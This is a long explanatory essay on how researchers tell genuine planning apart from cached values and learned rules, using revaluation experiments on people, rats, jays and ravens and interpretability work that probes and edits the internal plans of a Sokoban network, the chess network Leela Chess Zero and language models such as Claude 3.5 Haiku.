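People might also find links harder to learn than rewards. *The successor representation in high-risk drinking and alcohol-related contexts* includes simulations of such a learner, which is entirely model-based but updates rewards three times as fast as links. A second experiment in the original research tested this possibility with a change in reward that should mislead a learner using a successor representation.

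Players moved through the rooms of a castle, making two choices in a row. Suppose the left door leads to a room with a choice of treasures worth 0 or 5, and the right door to a room with a choice of treasures worth 5 or 10. Players learn to go right for the 10, and to take the 5 if they are on the left. Then, starting only in these two rooms, they discover that the treasure worth 0 is now worth 20. The best plan is now to go left and take the 20. But a successor representation records where the player used to end up after going left, which was at the 5, so a player relying on one would still go right.

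The researchers recruited 115 people for this experiment and excluded 27 who had not learned the original rewards. The remaining 88 switched doors less often after this change than after an ordinary change in reward, and about as often as after a change in the links. They had all learned about the new treasure by seeing its reward, so difficulty learning the links cannot explain the result.

That is good evidence that people store some predictions about where their choices will lead over several steps. It is weaker evidence about how any one person combines methods, because it comes from comparing group averages. If half the players always recalculated and half never did, the averages would look as if each player did some of both. Players might also have mentally replayed the path from the start during the break, using each imagined step to correct their stored predictions. They could then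 choose correctly without working anything out when they chose.

### The two-step task

A revaluation test gives one informative choice per change, so experimenters have to keep inventing new games. In 2011 Nathaniel Daw and colleagues introduced a task in which almost every choice is informative. A player first picks A or B. A leads to the left screen 70% of the time and to the right screen 30% of the time, while B does the reverse. Each screen offers two more options, whose chances of paying out drift slowly.

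The occasional moves are informative because the two methods predict different choices after them. Suppose a player picks A, lands on the right screen through an occasional move, and wins. A player using the simplest cached values would raise the score for A and tend to pick it again. A player who uses the links would now value the right screen more and switch to B, which is more likely to lead there. If the player doesn't win after an occasional move, the two predictions reverse. Daw and colleagues found signs of both patterns in people's choices.

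Thomas Akam, Rui Costa and Peter Dayan showed in 2015 that strategies without any such reasoning can produce the second pattern. One of these can be written as four rules:

| Last result | Next choice |
|---|---|
| Won on the left screen | A |
| Lost on the left screen | B |
| Won on the right screen | B |
| Lost on the right screen | A |

A player who follows these rules switches to B after an unexpected win on the right, as someone who used the links would. But the rules contain no probabilities, and following them doesn't require predicting which screen will appear. An animal could learn them through ordinary reward over many sessions, by treating the last result as part of its present situation. The risk of mistaking this for foresight is greatest in the simplified versions of the task that experimenters use with animals, which often need long training and make the last win a better guide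 to where the next one will be.

In 2020 Carolina Feher da Silva and Todd Hare found that people behaved much more like pure model-based learners when they were given clearer instructions. Some of the behaviour that looked habitual in earlier experiments may therefore have come from players who were using a wrong model of the game.

Reversing the links would help distinguish the two kinds of player. If A starts leading mostly to the right screen and the player learns this separately, someone who uses the links should swap A and B at once, while someone who follows the four rules would have to unlearn them gradually through disappointing results.

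### Preparing for a need not yet felt

A rat in a devaluation experiment acts on what it wants now, while people also act on what they will want later. *The Planning of Action as a Cognitive and Biological Phenomenon* (Gulz, 1991) gives the example of two friends on the last day of a holiday. One suggests a late night out. The other does not feel tired, but she stays in because she expects to be tired on the ferry the next day. Gulz found it hard to imagine a dog or a chimpanzee making a plan for the evening.

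Animals can learn facts that they have no use for yet. Dolan and Dayan describe thirsty rats that pressed a lever for either water or a salt solution. When the experimenters later deprived all the rats of salt, those that had worked for the salt solution pressed more than the others, although the lever now produced nothing. They had learned that the solution was salty before they needed salt. But they acted on this only once they needed it, so the experiment does not show preparation for a future need.

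In 2007 Caroline Raby and colleagues looked for such preparation in western scrub-jays, which hide food and come back for it. For six days, each jay woke up shut in one of two rooms, switching rooms each morning. The jays always got breakfast in one room and never in the other. In the evenings they had pine nuts ground to powder, which they could not hide. One evening they unexpectedly got whole nuts and could hide them in either room. They hid about three times as many in the room without breakfast.

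The jays had never hidden food in these rooms before, so hiding it there could not have a cached value from past success. But a jay might associate one room with hunger and tend to hide food wherever it has been hungry, without expecting to be there the next morning. In a second experiment, Raby and colleagues therefore provided breakfast in both rooms, always peanuts in one and dog food in the other. When the jays could hide both foods, they hid more of each in the room that had not provided it at breakfast. An association between a room and hunger cannot explain that, though a tendency to spread each kind of food around could.

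Sérgio Correia, Anthony Dickinson and Nicola Clayton tried to separate present from future appetite more directly, also in 2007. They let jays eat their fill of one food before hiding food, and of a different food before recovering it. At first the jays hid less of the food they had just eaten. By the second round they hid more of it, so present appetite is unlikely to explain their choice. But by then they had already recovered food once, when they preferred that food, so reward could have strengthened the habit of hiding it.

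Can Kabadayi and Mathias Osvath (2017) tested ravens on tasks unrelated to hiding food. The ravens learned to open a box by dropping a particular stone into it. Later, with the box gone, an experimenter offered them a tray holding the stone and several useless objects. The ravens usually took the stone and used it when the box returned after a further wait. They also learned to save a token that they could exchange for food, and they planned successfully with delays of up to 17 hours.

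Jonathan Redshaw and colleagues objected that the stone had repeatedly led to food in training and the other objects had not. A raven might therefore prefer the stone anywhere, just as a person might pick up a coin without planning to buy anything. In 2018 Johan Lind simulated a learner in which objects acquire value from the rewards that follow them. The simulated learner reproduced the main results, and even passed up a small piece of food for the tool because the tool had acquired a higher value.

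Kabadayi and Osvath found that ravens chose the tool over immediate food more often when they could use it straight away than when they had to wait, which suggests that they took the delay into account. But a stored value can also be lower in situations where reward has usually come later. A devaluation test would be more informative. Experimenters would let the raven discover, without the stone, that the box now contains only food it dislikes, and then offer it the tray. The stone's stored value would be unchanged, so a raven that relied on that value would still take the stone.

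The ravens also probably wanted the food in the box when they chose the stone, so the raven experiments tested preparation for an absent object, while the jay experiments tested preparation for a different appetite.

### What the tests would ask of a single cell

A cell can easily prepare for a need it does not yet feel if it inherits a suitable response. Cyanobacteria change their membranes on short, warm days, weeks before the cold arrives. The jays were interesting because they had learned about two arbitrary rooms within a week. An equivalent test for a cell would use an invented schedule, such as a harmless chemical that is followed by cold in only one kind of medium. It would check whether cells respond correctly when they have experienced both media but have never prepared in either.

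A devaluation test for *E. coli* would use its tendency to switch on maltose genes when lactose arrives. The experimenter would make maltose harmful for a while, with no lactose present, then restore normal conditions and add lactose. The cells would pass if they no longer switched on the maltose genes in preparation. The experimenter would have to remove everything that had made maltose harmful before adding the lactose, because it might suppress the genes directly. Plenty of glucose, for example, suppresses the genes for other sugars whether or not the cells have revalued maltose. The test would also have to fit within a cell's lifetime, or the experimenter would have to rule out selection among its descendants.

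To test a cell that uses a clock to prepare for dawn, one could make bright light harmful during a few flashes in the middle of the night and see whether the cell prepared less before the next dawn. Moving dawn would be a poor substitute because light resets the clock, so the cell would adjust to the new time in the same way whether or not daylight was useful.

A cell would probably fail these tests, but failure has several possible causes and can be misleading, as experiments on rats by Balleine and colleagues show. Thirsty rats learned to make two responses in sequence, such as pulling a chain and then pressing a lever, to get sucrose. Some were injected with lithium chloride straight after their only session with sucrose, and others six hours later, too late to make them dislike the taste. The next day, with no sucrose available, the rats injected straight away made the second response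 less often than the others did, but made the first just as often.

A second experiment suggests that the first response was not a habit. All the rats had the injection straight away, and half of them then tasted the sucrose again before the test. Those rats made the first response less often. They seem to have known all along what it led to, but had to taste the sucrose again to learn that they no longer liked it. Rescorla, by contrast, found that rats could respond to devaluation without tasting the food again. Balleine and colleagues attribute the difference to how close a response is to the food. They think that responses near the food depend partly on a more automatic attraction to it, so a rat's success with such a response may also be weak evidence that it chooses by consequences.

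A system can also have a model that is out of date. If its figure for heat loss were outdated, the heating simulator would still account for a new electricity price, but not for a window left open all winter. It would therefore respond to changed rewards but not to changed links between states, much like a successor representation, even though it simulates every hour of the evening. This is why the experimenters checked that human players had learned which middle state was now better before asking them about the starting states.

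Failing a revaluation test is good evidence that a particular response did not use the changed information. Showing that the system has no model would also require ruling out that it failed to learn the change or its new preference, or that it had a model that controlled some other response.

### The lookup table

Passing has limits too. In the six-state example there are only four situations that swaps can produce, and a table with four entries gets them all right:

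| Rewards swapped? | Links swapped? | Start |
|---|---|---|
| No | No | 1 |
| Yes | No | 2 |
| No | Yes | 2 |
| Yes | Yes | 1 |

A system that used this table would pass both revaluation tests on the first attempt. It would have to detect the swaps, but not work out where either start leads. It could even follow a shorter rule instead of the table, choosing state 1 after an even number of swaps and state 2 after an odd number.

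More tests can expose this. If the reward in state 5 falls from 10 to 0.5 and nothing else changes, state 2 is now better, even though nothing has been swapped. For each such case the experimenter adds, someone can add an entry to the table. With two possible arrangements of the links and two rewards that can each be any whole number from 0 to 99, the table needs 2 × 100 × 100 = 20,000 entries.

The same reply works for any finite set of tests, because a table that lists the right response to every history of observations in those tests will pass them all. In 1981 the philosopher Ned Block used this argument against defining intelligence by behaviour. He imagined a machine that stored every sensible conversation up to a certain length and just looked up its next line.

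Such a table, like the robot's full table, would be far too large to build in practice, and something must also have filled in the right answers. An entry for Raby's two rooms could not have evolved, and ordinary training cannot provide answers to situations that an experimenter invents afterwards. New combinations of familiar facts are therefore the most informative tests, because anyone explaining success without a model has to find a general rule that covers them. The jays' critics proposed such rules, so their objections are stronger than the mere possibility of a table.

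Even a perfect record on new combinations would not show when the system computed its choices. A rat might compare two paths at a junction, or it might have done so earlier, while resting, and stored the result. Timing offers some hints. Dolan and Dayan describe rats that pause at junctions and look back and forth. The rats do this less as they learn the maze, and those that do it more tend to learn better. People's slower answers after a link swap likewise suggest some extra calculation then. But a system can be slow for other reasons, such as searching a long table, and an engineer could add a delay to a lookup table to match a planner's timing.

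## Planning inside networks trained to play games

When researchers cannot tell from behaviour alone whether a system is planning or using a lookup table, they can examine its internal workings. In an artificial neural network, they can record every number the network computes, change any of these numbers, and run the same situation again. Some of the most detailed evidence of this kind comes from a network that plays the box-pushing puzzle Sokoban and another that plays chess.

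### Reading a forecast and changing it

A neural network turns an input into an output through a series of layers. Each layer computes numbers, called activations, from the previous layer's numbers. Training adjusts the weights in these calculations until the outputs are good, but nobody decides what each activation stands for. Researchers who suspect that a network holds a forecast have to search its activations for it.

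They usually start with a probe, a small separate model trained to read a given property from the activations. A linear probe gives each possible answer *k* a score:

score of *k* = *w*ₖ · *g*

Here *g* is the list of activations and *w*ₖ is the list of weights the probe learned for that answer. The dot means multiplying each activation by its weight and adding up the results. The probe outputs the answer with the highest score.

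A probe can succeed by computing the forecast itself. In the earlier heating example, the unheated room's temperature two hours later is 0.9025 times the indoor temperature plus 0.0975 times the outdoor temperature. A linear probe could learn this formula and compute a good forecast from any controller that stores the two readings, even one that runs the heater by a fixed rule.

Researchers guard against a probe computing the forecast itself by keeping the probe small and by training the same kind of probe on something that cannot contain the forecast, such as the network's raw input or a copy of the network with random weights. Jenner, Kapur and colleagues (2024), in *Evidence of Learned Look-Ahead in a Chess-Playing Neural Network*, trained a probe to read which move a chess network would make after its opponent's reply. The probe was right 92% of the time on the trained network and 15%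 of the time on a copy with random weights, so it can't have computed the move entirely by itself.

A network may compute a forecast that has no effect on its actions, like the forecast on the heating unit's screen. In *Planning in a recurrent neural network that plays Sokoban*, Taufeeque, Quirke and colleagues (2024) used a probe to read from the network's activations the direction in which the player would leave each square. The probe scored 72% on F1, a measure that combines how often its predictions are right with how many of the real cases it finds. But when they changed the activations to alter the probe's prediction, the player's move changed to match in only 7% of cases.

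This kind of change is called an intervention. A simple way to make one is to add the probe's weights for an answer to the activations. Suppose two activations are 1 and 2, and the probe's weights for "right" are 3 and 4. The score for "right" is 3 × 1 + 4 × 2 = 11. Adding the weights changes the activations to 4 and 6 and raises the score to 36. If the network uses this information to choose its moves, it should now be more likely to go right.

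Interventions need controls too, because a large enough change to almost any activation can disrupt a network. Researchers compare the result with the effect of random changes of the same size, and check that behaviour changes in the way they predicted. A failed intervention is harder to interpret, because the network may hold the same information in several places, or the probe may be reading activations that only correlate with the ones that affect behaviour. Nainani, Watts and colleagues (2025), in *Detecting and Characterizing Planning in Language Models*, similarly require that a future word can be read from the model's activations and that it already influences the words leading up to it.

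### A network with no built-in search

In Sokoban, the player pushes boxes around a walled grid until each one is on a target. The player cannot pull boxes, so a box in a corner stays there, and a single wrong push can make a level unsolvable. Most levels in these studies have four boxes, four targets and a playable area of eight by eight squares.

Guez, Mirza and colleagues (2019), in *An Investigation of Model-Free Planning*, trained a network to play using only rewards. It gained points for putting boxes on targets and for finishing a level, and lost a little for every step. It had no built-in model of the game or procedure for searching through moves. Its memory is laid out like the board, with a set of activations for each square. The version that later researchers studied runs through its three layers three times before every move. After training, the network solved 99% of new levels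 of ordinary difficulty.

Guez and colleagues judged planning by its effects, namely whether the network handled new layouts, learned from a limited number of levels, and benefited from extra computing time. To test the last of these, they blocked its moves for up to ten steps at the start of a level while it kept computing from the same board. Success on harder levels rose by about 5%.

A system that only looked up its next move would gain nothing from waiting, but a network could benefit from extra time even if it didn't plan. For example, information about a distant wall might take several steps to reach the part of its memory that uses it.

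### Redirecting the agent

In *Interpreting Emergent Planning in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning*, Bush, Chung and colleagues (2025) looked for plans inside a network of the same design. By their definition, a system plans if it forms possible sequences of actions, evaluates them by predicting their consequences, and is influenced by them when it acts.

For every square, they probed for the direction from which the player would next step onto it and the direction in which the player would next push a box off it. Either answer could also be "never". The correct answers depend on the player's later moves, so the researchers could fill them in only after each game had finished.

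Accuracy is misleading here because "never" is the right answer for most squares. If the player pushes boxes off only 6 of the 64 squares, a probe that always answers "never" is right 91% of the time while finding none of the pushes. Bush and colleagues therefore averaged the F1 scores for the five possible answers.

Probes that read the network's activations did far better than probes that read the board. Adding the eight neighbouring squares to the input greatly improved the board probes but barely improved the activation probes. This suggests that the network's activations at each square already contained the information needed to predict the push or step there. Each single-square probe had only 160 weights, so it had little capacity to compute a solution itself.

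When Bush and colleagues drew the probe's answers as arrows on the board, the arrows tended to form connected routes from boxes to targets. They then kept the player still for five steps, which gave the network 15 extra runs through its layers, and the arrows became better predictions of what the player later did. During training, the network began to benefit reliably from extra time only once probes could read these routes well. This explains Guez and colleagues' result more specifically than a general benefit from more computing would.

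For the intervention, Bush and colleagues built levels with a short route, which the network normally takes, and a longer one. They added the probe's weights for "never" along the short route and its weights for a direction at the start of the longer one. They counted an intervention as a success only if the player then solved the level by the longer route.

| What they redirected | Change | Layer 1 | Layer 2 | Layer 3 |
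|---|---|---|---|---|
| The player's path | Probe's weights | 94.6% | 90.1% | 98.8% |
| The player's path | Random weights | 33.7% | 29.8% | 27.8% |
| A box's path | Probe's weights | 56.2% | 72.7% | 80.6% |
| A box's path | Random weights | 31.5% | 30.9% | 4.1% |

A control matters here because several of the random changes sent the player the long way about 30% of the time. Changes made with the probe's weights worked much better in every layer. The researchers had marked only the start of the longer route, so the network had to supply the rest. The edited activations therefore seem to feed a process that builds routes, rather than only triggering a single move.

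These levels were simple and purpose-built. At about the same time, Taufeeque and colleagues (2024) ran similar interventions on difficult standard levels, using a more precise method that changed the activations only as much as necessary. Their probe for the direction of box pushes had an F1 score of 86%, and changing its output redirected the box 49% of the time. The figure rose to 82.5% when they counted a push in any of the three other directions as a success, provided that it did not obviously get the box stuck.

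Despite the interventions, the network avoided many of the pushes that would have ruined the level, and it usually returned to a better plan once the researchers stopped intervening. Both results suggest that the network does some checking of where a push leads. Taufeeque and colleagues also offer a less interesting explanation, which is that they edited only one square at a time, so the activations for other squares may still have contradicted the edit.

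The player sometimes walks in a circle without touching a box, usually in the first few steps, even though every step costs points. The readable plan improved by 0.96 points of F1 per step during these circles, compared with 0.60 at similar times in other games. Forcing the network to wait for six steps at the start removed about three-quarters of the early circles. Training seems to have favoured delaying an irreversible push until the plan is better. This is hard to explain if the plan has no influence on the moves.

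### Where the network stores its plan

In *Path Channels and Plan Extension Kernels*, Taufeeque, Tucker and colleagues (2025) later found that they could read the plan without a probe. The network's memory consists of 96 channels, each a grid with one activation for every square. In many of them, a strong activation on a square means that a box there will move in a particular direction, such as right. Others do the same for the player or combine several directions. They call these channels, 59 in all, path channels.

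They tested the label by erasing what a channel had carried over from earlier steps, while letting the network recompute it from the current board. Doing this to all 59 path channels cut the share of levels solved by 57.6%, compared with 10.5% for the other 37 channels. The larger number of path channels does not fully explain the difference, because erasing a random 37 of them still cut the share solved by 41.3%.

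Some path channels predict moves up to about 10 steps ahead, and others predict moves about 10 to 50 steps ahead. This division lets the network hold two plans for the same square, which a rule that stored one preferred direction per square could not do. For example, if one box will go right from a square in three steps and another will go down from it in twenty, the short-term "right" channel is active at that square and the long-term "down" channel stores the later push. Until the first box moves, the "right" activation suppresses the short-term "down" channel. The suppression then ends, and the plan for the later push moves into the short-term "down" channel.

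Taufeeque and colleagues then intervened on 10,000 moves, changing the channels to make the player do something else:

| What they changed | Player's move changed as intended |
|---|---|
| Channels for the immediate next action, just before the output | 99.7% |
| Box channels | 86.3% |
| Player channels | 53.2% |
| Box probe from 2024 | 82.5% |
| Player probe from 2024 | 20.7% |

The highest figure is the least informative about planning. Any network has activations that determine its next move, so changing them should change the move whether or not the network plans. The results for the box channels are more informative because those channels also represent pushes many steps away.

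In the 2024 result, information about the player's path seemed to have little effect, partly because the probe gave weight to channels that only correlated with the plan. The player channels themselves had a much larger effect. An intervention through a probe can therefore underestimate how much a network uses its forecast. The researchers think even 53.2% is too low, because the player channels matter only when the player is not pushing a box, and the researchers did not exclude moves when it was pushing one.

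### How a plan grows

Because the plan is stored in known places, Taufeeque and colleagues could examine the weights that build it. These weights form kernels, small grids used to compute a square's new activation from the activations of the squares around it. The network first marks likely pushes next to the boxes and targets. Some kernels then extend each route forwards from a box, and others extend it backwards from a target.

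In a corridor of eight squares, with a box on square 1 and the target on square 8, the player has to push the box right from each of squares 1 to 7. A network could plan this route by marking squares 1 and 7, then extending both ends by one square at a time. It would mark squares 2 and 6, then 3 and 5, and the two ends would meet at square 4 on the third extension. Working only forwards from the box would take six extensions.

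The kernels contain part of a model of the game, because they extend routes in a pattern that matches how a push moves a box. Walls produce negative activations, which stop routes from passing through them. Where two routes give different directions for the same square, the short-term channels suppress one another until only the strongest remains. Removing the connections between two competing directions left both routes active.

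In one larger level, the network's plan went wrong. The network started routes from both the box and the target. The route from the target, which it built backwards, reached a junction where it could go straight on or turn. The kernels for going straight have larger weights than those for turning, so the straight route suppressed the other. The straight route continued to a wall, turned, and ran into another wall.

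The second wall produced a strong negative activation at the end of the route. The network had built this route backwards from the target, so the kernels that normally extend routes forwards carried the negative value back along it, weakening it square by square. Once the straight route was weak enough at the junction, it no longer suppressed the turn. The network then extended the route in the new direction until it met the one coming from the box.

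To check this explanation, the researchers forced the activations at the wall to be positive. The network then kept the blocked route and tried to join the two halves through the wall. They also searched 512 levels for similar events, in which a planned push lost more than half its activation just after the activation at a neighbouring square turned negative. Making the neighbouring activation positive prevented the loss in 85.1% of cases in the long-term channels and 48.9% in the short-term ones, where negative activations also serve other purposes.

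This is unusually good evidence of revision. The researchers can say what starts it and how it spreads, and they can prevent it.

It also shows that the network compares routes crudely. In 2024, Taufeeque and colleagues looked for a separate estimate of how good each plan was and did not find one. They concluded, with low confidence, that the network does not generate several complete plans and choose the best. The later work suggests that the activations themselves partly serve as this estimate, since targets strengthen a route, walls weaken it, and the network selects the strongest route.

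The network does not choose between routes by the reward each would bring. In one test, a level had routes of 13 and 7 squares, and researchers set the network's memory so that both were two squares from completion. The network chose the longer route, although every extra step lowers the score. When they left three squares to fill in on the longer route and two on the shorter, it chose the shorter. It seems to favour whichever route connects first. Routes grow one square at a time, so in ordinary play the first to connect is usually the shortest.

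### Look-ahead in chess

The chess evidence came earlier and concerns a much larger network. Leela Chess Zero is a strong chess engine that combines a neural network with a search through future moves. Jenner and colleagues studied the network alone, which takes a position and gives a probability for each legal move in one pass through its 15 layers. Leela's developers had trained the network to match the results of search. That training makes it more plausible that the network looks ahead, but it might instead have learned to imitate the results without looking ahead.

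Jenner and colleagues selected about 22,500 puzzles that the network solved and a weaker version did not. In one, White moves a knight to g6, Black's pawn has to take it, and White then checkmates by moving a rook to h4. If the network looks ahead, information about h4 should affect its choice of the knight move.

The main method was to run the network on a slightly altered position and copy its activations for one square into a run on the original position. When that square was where the player's second move would land, the network's support for the correct first move fell by the equivalent of a drop from 50% to 13%. Even the most influential of the unrelated squares had a much smaller average effect, equivalent to a drop from 50% to about 37%.

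Jenner and colleagues also found a component that carries information from this later square back to the square of the first move. Setting a single number in it to zero had a large effect in more than a tenth of the puzzles, equivalent to a fall from 50% to 18% or lower. Together with the probe, this is good evidence that the network uses information about later moves. But the puzzles were chosen to require look-ahead, and the researchers followed only one line of play in each and did not test whether the network compares lines.

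Jenner and colleagues had found look-ahead to the third move, counting both players' moves. *Understanding the learned look-ahead behavior of chess neural networks* (Cruz, 2025) found effects from the fifth move and some from the seventh, although probes decoded the seventh poorly. The effects varied a lot with features of the position, such as whether the opponent captures on the square where the player has just moved and whether checkmate is near.

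To study alternative lines, Cruz used 609 puzzles in which the network gave two good first moves about equal chances. Disrupting a square used later in one line often made the network more likely to choose the first move of the other. One would expect this if the later moves in a line made the network more likely to choose that line's first move.

Probes could read the opponent's replies, but disrupting the squares of those replies had no significant direct effect when they differed from the squares of the player's own moves. Jenner and colleagues suggest that the replies in such puzzles may be too obvious to matter. Alternatively, the network may have learned useful sequences of its own moves without working out how the opponent would answer. Cruz concludes that the experiments cannot distinguish planning from sophisticated pattern matching.

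Sandmann, Lapuschkin and Samek (2025) later found, in *The Algorithm Is Not the Behavior*, that even working look-ahead does not always determine the move. For each layer, they worked out which move the network would choose if it stopped there. They collected 8,648 puzzles in which some intermediate layer favoured the winning move but the final output did not. Nearly half of these puzzles end in checkmate.

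The look-ahead seemed to be working in these puzzles. Probes decoded the later move with up to 79% accuracy, compared with 90% in puzzles that the network solved. In one puzzle, cutting the connection from the later square reduced the probability of the winning move from 5.8% to 1.0%, so the forecast was making that move more likely, but not enough for the network to choose it.

Sandmann and colleagues attribute the failures to the last layers' bias toward safe play. In 68.3% of these puzzles, the network replaced the winning move, often a sacrifice, with a quiet one. Changing the activations near the end of the network, so that it gave less weight to reducing the opponent's threats, recovered 71.7% of the lost solutions.

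Part of that improvement may have a simpler cause. Puzzles reward aggressive moves, and in a general set of puzzles, the same change also let the network solve 34.4% of those that no layer had solved before. It also made the network fail some puzzles that it used to get right. Still, the study shows that researchers can't predict what a system will do just by finding a forecast that affects its choice. They also need to know how strong that effect is compared with other influences on the choice.

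### Planning or learned heuristics?

One objection is that these networks have only learned rules of thumb for a particular game. A chess player can learn to look for knight moves that attack two pieces at once, without considering what happens next. A Sokoban player can learn to push boxes towards nearby targets.

The interventions on the Sokoban network and its revision of blocked routes answer much of this objection. A rule that chose each push from the present board would not need to store pushes up to 50 steps ahead, and editing those stored pushes would not redirect the player along a new route. The dead end is even harder to explain with such a rule, because a conflict between the plan and a wall caused the plan to change.

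The Sokoban network plans because its kernels together produce and test a route before the system follows it. Each kernel applies a simple rule to neighbouring squares, but ordinary search programs, such as the route-finding program described earlier, also plan by combining simple steps.

The evidence for planning is weaker in chess. Later moves affect the network's choice, and there is some sign that alternatives compete, but nobody has observed the network building a line of play, finding a flaw in it and switching to another. The network is also sensitive to particular patterns of captures and checkmates, which is fairly consistent with it using a large collection of learned tactics rather than planning.

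The Sokoban network rejects routes that hit walls, which is a kind of evaluation by consequences, but it does not seem to compare workable routes to see which is better. It probably plans by Bush and colleagues' definition, but the evidence would not meet a definition that required choosing the plan with the best predicted reward.

The network also could not pass a test that changed the value of an outcome, because it receives no information about rewards after training. If pushing a box onto one target began to reduce the score, the network would presumably keep pushing boxes there until further training changed its weights. It handles changes to routes better, and Bush and colleagues show examples of its plan adapting when walls appear or disappear during a level. This is easier than the link swaps that psychologists give people, because the new wall appears in the network's input and the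 network does not have to combine facts learned at different times.

Taufeeque and colleagues' 2024 network was trained only on 10-by-10 grids, including the outer walls. When they replaced its output stage with one that worked on any size of grid, it solved some larger levels, including long zig-zags on grids up to 15 by 15. It failed on 16-by-16 grids, however much extra computing time it had. The 2025 study found that it failed because activations fade as a route gets longer. Multiplying the weights that update the network's memory by 1.2 let it solve zig-zags on grids up to 25 by 25.

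The method extends to larger boards, which a table of memorised positions would not, so it is general within Sokoban. But the kernels describe only how Sokoban boxes move. Bush and colleagues found signs of planning in a simplified Pac-Man game and in a network of a different design, but they leave open whether an ordinary network would learn to plan in an ordinary environment. Taufeeque and colleagues found the same kinds of channels and kernels in four more networks trained from different random starting points. All of them had the same design and played the same game, so the result is repeatable but has not been shown to be widespread. Some behaviour remains unexplained, such as how the network decides when to switch from one box to another.

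More recent work has not settled the question. In *Can AI Agents Make Open-Ended Scientific Discovery?*, Du and Chung (2026) gave teams of AI research agents a trained Sokoban network and asked whether it formed plans, without showing them Bush and colleagues' findings. The agents recovered 75.8% of those findings on average. They were better at probing than at intervening, and missed that the network plans routes from both ends. The study measures how well AI agents do research and adds no new result about planning in the network.

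Changing the rules would be more informative. Cruz suggests trying the chess network on slightly modified chess. In Sokoban, researchers could go further and edit the network's internal version of a rule. If they weakened only the kernels that extend a push to the right, the network should have trouble planning long pushes to the right but not in other directions. It should still make a single push to the right when a box is next to its target.

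## Planning inside language models

A language model is a neural network that continues text one token (usually a word or part of a word) at a time, and each token becomes part of the input for the next. In the Sokoban network, researchers could look for planned pushes on a map of the board. A language model has no such map, so researchers first have to decide what would count as a plan.

A language model that outputs one token at a time may still look ahead. People speak one word at a time but can plan what they will say, and a heating controller that uses model predictive control plans a whole evening of heating before carrying out only the first step.

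Training a model to predict the next token doesn't rule out preparation for later ones either. The model computes activations at each token, and it can read them again when it produces later tokens. Wu, Morris and Levine (2024), in *Do Language Models Plan Ahead for Future Tokens?*, explain why training can reward this. For three tokens, the total error is

ℓ₁(θ₁) + ℓ₂(θ₁, θ₂) + ℓ₃(θ₁, θ₂, θ₃)

Here ℓ₁ is the error on the first token, θ₁ stands for the weights the model uses at that position, and so on. Training reduces the total error, and θ₁ affects all three errors, so training can favour a computation at the first position that helps only with predicting the third token. In practice the model uses the same weights at every position, but the argument still works.

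Another objection is that a model uses the same amount of computation on every token, however hard the problem. Maar, Paperno and colleagues accept in *What's the plan?* (2026) that this may rule out principled reasoning, but they think it leaves room for simpler planning, like the kind people do while speaking. A model can also write out a plan and then follow it. It is harder to tell whether models do latent planning, which happens in their activations and never appears in their text.

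### Preparing for later tokens

Wu and colleagues distinguish two reasons why activations at one token might help with later tokens. In pre-caching, the model computes something because it will be useful later, even if it has no use now. With breadcrumbs, the model computes something for the current token that also happens to help later.

"Do Language Models Plan Ahead for Future Tokens?" uses myopic training to test whether a model prepares information for later tokens or only computes what the current token needs, which then happens to be useful later. Myopic training stops errors on later tokens from changing the computations at earlier ones. A myopic model can still read its earlier activations, but training never adjusts them to help with later tokens.

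The first experiment used a task that should require pre-caching. At each step, the model received a number *x* and usually had to repeat it, but occasionally it had to add up sin(10*x*) for the previous ten numbers. A two-layer model can do this if it computes each sine when the number arrives and adds up the stored results later, so that it doesn't have to compute ten sines at once.

In one version, the model had to give the sum on only 1% of steps, so about 90% of the stored sines were never used. The ordinary model still learned to compute them. Its scaled error was 0.096, compared with 1.10 for the myopic model and 1.26 for a model that always answered zero.

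The difference was much smaller on ordinary text. Wu and colleagues trained versions of GPT-2, a small language model with 124 million parameters (adjustable weights). The ordinary version had an error of 3.28 and the myopic one 3.40, so the myopic version typically gave the correct token about 11% less probability. A version that could not read earlier positions at all had an error of 5.33. Most of the benefit of earlier text therefore did not depend on pre-caching. In further experiments with models of up to 2.8 billion parameters, pre-caching mattered more in larger models.

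Rofin, Naghiyev and Hahn (2026), in *Understanding the Emergence of Seemingly Useless Features in Next-Token Predictors*, add a third explanation, which they call circuit sharing. A model uses the same weights at every position, so something it learns to compute where it is useful may also appear where it is not. A computation with no present use is therefore not necessarily preparation. In one of their tasks, the first half of each sequence was random and the second half repeated the most common token so far. Models tracked the most common token during the first half, where it could not help them predict anything, partly because of circuit sharing.

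Rofin and colleagues also found that myopic training had a larger effect in tiny models that wrote children's stories, raising the error from 2.53 to 3.29. Grammatical information was about equally readable from the myopic and ordinary models, so pre-caching seems to matter for something other than simple syntax.

Rofin and colleagues then studied Gemma 2, a Google model with 2 billion parameters. They removed individual features, which are patterns of activation that each tend to stand for one concept, and compared the effect on the next token with the effect on later ones. They also trained a simple predictor to read upcoming tokens from the activations. The predictor relied less on the features that mainly affected later tokens, which they take as strong evidence for breadcrumbs and against implicit planning.

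The first conclusion is reasonable for average text, but the second doesn't follow, because a plan can also help with the present token. If a model has already selected the word "accountant", that helps it choose "an" now and "accountant" next. In Wu and colleagues' terms, this plan could be a breadcrumb, which a myopic model could learn.

### A rhyme chosen in advance

In the best-known example, published in 2025, Lindsey and colleagues gave Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Haiku the first line of a rhyming couplet, "He saw a carrot and had to grab it". The model continued with "His hunger was like a starving rabbit".

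Features for "rabbit" and "habit" were already active at the line break, before the model had written any of the second line, so it had not waited until the end of the line to look for a rhyme. When the researchers suppressed the "rabbit" features there, the model wrote that his hunger "was a powerful habit". The words before the rhyme changed too, because "like a starving" does not fit before "habit".

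The researchers could also insert a word that did not rhyme. When they activated features for "green" at the line break, the model wrote a different line that ended in "green". In 25 other poems, inserting "rabbit" or "green" produced a line ending in the inserted word 70% of the time.

This intervention resembles those on the Sokoban network and had a similar result. When the researchers changed the planned word, the model wrote a new line leading to it. But they found features for planned words in only about half of the poems they examined. Either the model does not always plan, or their method missed some of the plans. Maar and colleagues point out that outside researchers cannot repeat the experiment because Claude's weights are not public.

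### Two conditions for latent planning

Hanna and Ameisen (2026), in *Latent Planning Emerges with Scale*, turned this example into a definition. A model engages in latent planning if it has an internal representation of a later word or concept that meets two conditions:

- Forward planning: the representation causes the model to output that word or concept later, beyond the next token.
- Backward planning: the representation also causes the model to output earlier words that make room for it.

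They wanted to exclude cases in which a later word is merely predictable. A probe could read many future outputs from the activations of a model that always prints 0, 2, 4, 6 and so on, but the task needs no planning. Their other example is "The capital of Texas is Austin". A model might already represent "Austin" at the word "Texas", and removing that representation might stop it from printing "Austin" later. This would be forward planning only, since the model would presumably have printed "is" whatever the capital was.

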